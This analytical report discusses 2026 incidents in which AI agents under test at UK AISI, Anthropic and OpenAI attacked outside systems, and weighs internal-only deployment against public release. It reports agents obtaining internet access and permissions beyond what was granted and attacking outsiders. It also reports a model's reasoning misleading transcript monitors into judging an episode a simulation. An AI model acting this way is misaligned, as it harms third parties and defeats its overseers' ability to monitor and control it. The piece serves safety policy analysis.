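| UK AISI's test | One evaluation team | An open-source maintainer and other people online | Up to 3 days |
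| Anthropic's security tests | Staff running tests built by a partner | Companies whose data or accounts the models reached, and 15 systems that installed malicious software | About 7 months for the oldest case |
| Anthropic's October cases | Anthropic's staff | Website owners, including government agencies and the Philadelphia police | More than 2 months for the police tip |

Limiting access did not protect Hugging Face, which had no account to close and had not agreed to take part in a test. Vetting users would not have helped either, because the researchers in these cases were trying to make the models safer.

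For misaligned actions, a company needs to count the people and systems that the model can reach, separately from the number of users. One agent with open internet access can reach millions of computers, whether one researcher or a hundred are running it. Cutting off internet access can reduce the count almost to zero without removing any users.

In the hacking cases, the UK institute allowed internet access deliberately, Anthropic's partner left it on by mistake, and OpenAI's agents obtained it themselves. All three organisations had switched off cyber safeguards because a test with the filters on would measure the filters as well as the model. None had a monitor on the tests that could stop an agent before it reached an outsider.

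Impossible tasks also contributed to these incidents. OpenAI's agents concentrated on problems that no model had solved, some of the UK institute's prompts ruled out the intended solution, and one of Anthropic's models attacked outsiders after finding no way to abandon its task. A company can fix this with little effort by giving agents an approved way to stop and checking that each test has a solution. But it cannot check every task its engineers will set, and real work includes problems that nobody knows how to solve.

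The police tip fits this pattern less well, because filters for cyberattacks screen for dangerous technical requests and would probably not have flagged a short message about a murder.

### Stricter rules for internal use

OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. On 7 August, the day after it concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and required isolated environments for testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these standards. Monitors would read the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training, and trigger a review of anything risky. OpenAI also promised to give recommended security controls to outside groups that ran dangerous tests for it. These changes came almost four weeks before Astra's public rollout.

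OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some research was only slowly resuming. The company said it had moved staff to safety and security work and accepted significant costs and delays. It delayed training because the danger could arise before release, whereas a flaw in a product would normally delay the launch.

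The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model, so a day of tests that used $50,000 of computing would cost about $10,000 more. That is a small cost compared with a break-in at another company, but it gives researchers a reason to ask for exemptions from monitoring. The July incident happened in a part of OpenAI that the company's monitors did not cover.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that intervenes earlier. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent can do a great deal in the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for checking a severe alert. But a classifier that ends tasks automatically will sometimes ruin a legitimate test that has been running for a day.

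Both companies depend partly on monitors that read a model's reasoning, but that reasoning can mislead the monitors. Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the records of its earlier incidents. The monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the episode as a simulation. The live classifiers reliably caught the behaviour. This is a good reason for a company to check an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

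*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. UK AISI chose a less drastic rule that requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

Anthropic's rule protects outsiders better, but it makes some tests less realistic. A model that searches a simulated web may notice that it is simulated and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. If every internal test is simulated, a company may first see how its model behaves on the real internet when customers connect it. A small trial on the real internet, with a monitor that can block any action, would be a reasonable intermediate step.

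### Whether internal use is more dangerous

More than a year before these incidents, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned about the internal use of AI models. It argued that companies may put weaker safeguards on internal models than on products, and may give them wider permissions because a model is most useful to its developer when it can work on code, servers and research. It also argued that companies have less incentive to fix problems that no customer sees.

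In July 2026, the public was using Fable 5 with its classifiers on, while UK AISI was testing the same weights, as Mythos 5, with the classifiers off. UK AISI saw attacks on outsiders in about a fifth of its Mythos 5 runs but knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents in the company's own tests. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT.

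These comparisons concern the risk per task. If a safeguard makes attacks 100 times rarer, a public service with 1,000 times as many similar tasks would still have ten times as many attacks. But few customers regularly ask a chatbot to solve hacking problems that may have no solution, so the number of similar tasks may grow far less than 1,000-fold.

Permissions are harder to assess. OpenAI's agents started with few permissions and gained most of their access without being granted it. The tests would have looked safe if judged only by the permissions a company intended to grant. If a model is good at finding vulnerabilities, the company also has to consider what the model could reach if one barrier failed.

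The evidence on incentives is mixed. Staff let a test continue after an alert, but the published documents do not show whether they felt pressure to finish it or misjudged the danger. Once the incidents were public, both companies spent heavily on investigations and published unflattering details. Apollo's argument mainly concerns the period before disclosure, when a company can keep a problem to itself.

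Defenders of narrow access have a very strong argument when it comes to misuse. A company knows everyone who uses an internal model, can monitor all their work, and can shut the model down without cutting off any customers. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. If thousands of people had downloaded those weights, OpenAI could not have done this, and anyone with a copy could have launched such attacks deliberately.

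Limiting the harm from misaligned actions depends on how quickly someone notices them. In the UK institute's test, agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before the institute shut everything down, which took an hour. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents throughout June. A company can closely monitor internal use, but these organisations had not yet set up monitoring where they needed it.

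These incidents do not show that internal use is usually more dangerous than public use. Most of the worst ones came from tests in which the model's task was to attack computers, which is unlike an engineer's normal work. Internal failures may also be easier to count, because a developer can search its own transcripts thoroughly but knows much less about what its models do on customers' machines.

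### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November, some people at the leading companies wanted to narrow access permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees proposed using new frontier models only inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training them altogether.

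The case for internal use is that the public can get some of a model's benefits without having access to it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which anyone can read without using the model. Companies could offer scientific or business results in the same way. Criminals would not get a tool for breaking into banks, and outsiders could not remove the model's safeguards.

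Anthropic's spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

The incidents support Anthropic's answer better than they support the proposal. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was already restricted to internal use. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only after the model's 24-hour review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment cannot be the main form of control. It recommends widening access in stages, monitoring the model live and repeatedly deciding whether it may continue.

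An internal-only policy could also weaken outside scrutiny. A model that never launches may never get a system card. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. A company that could not sell the model to the public would have to recover the cost of training by using it for more internal work, including research on its successors.

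Stopping training would avoid the misuse and internal accidents that a new model might cause, but it would also give up the model's benefits, and competitors might continue training theirs. A company that keeps training a model it cannot reliably control has to limit what the model can access, regardless of who is allowed to use it. These limits make the model less useful, because without access to the internet, the company's code or its servers, it can do much less of the work that made it worth keeping.
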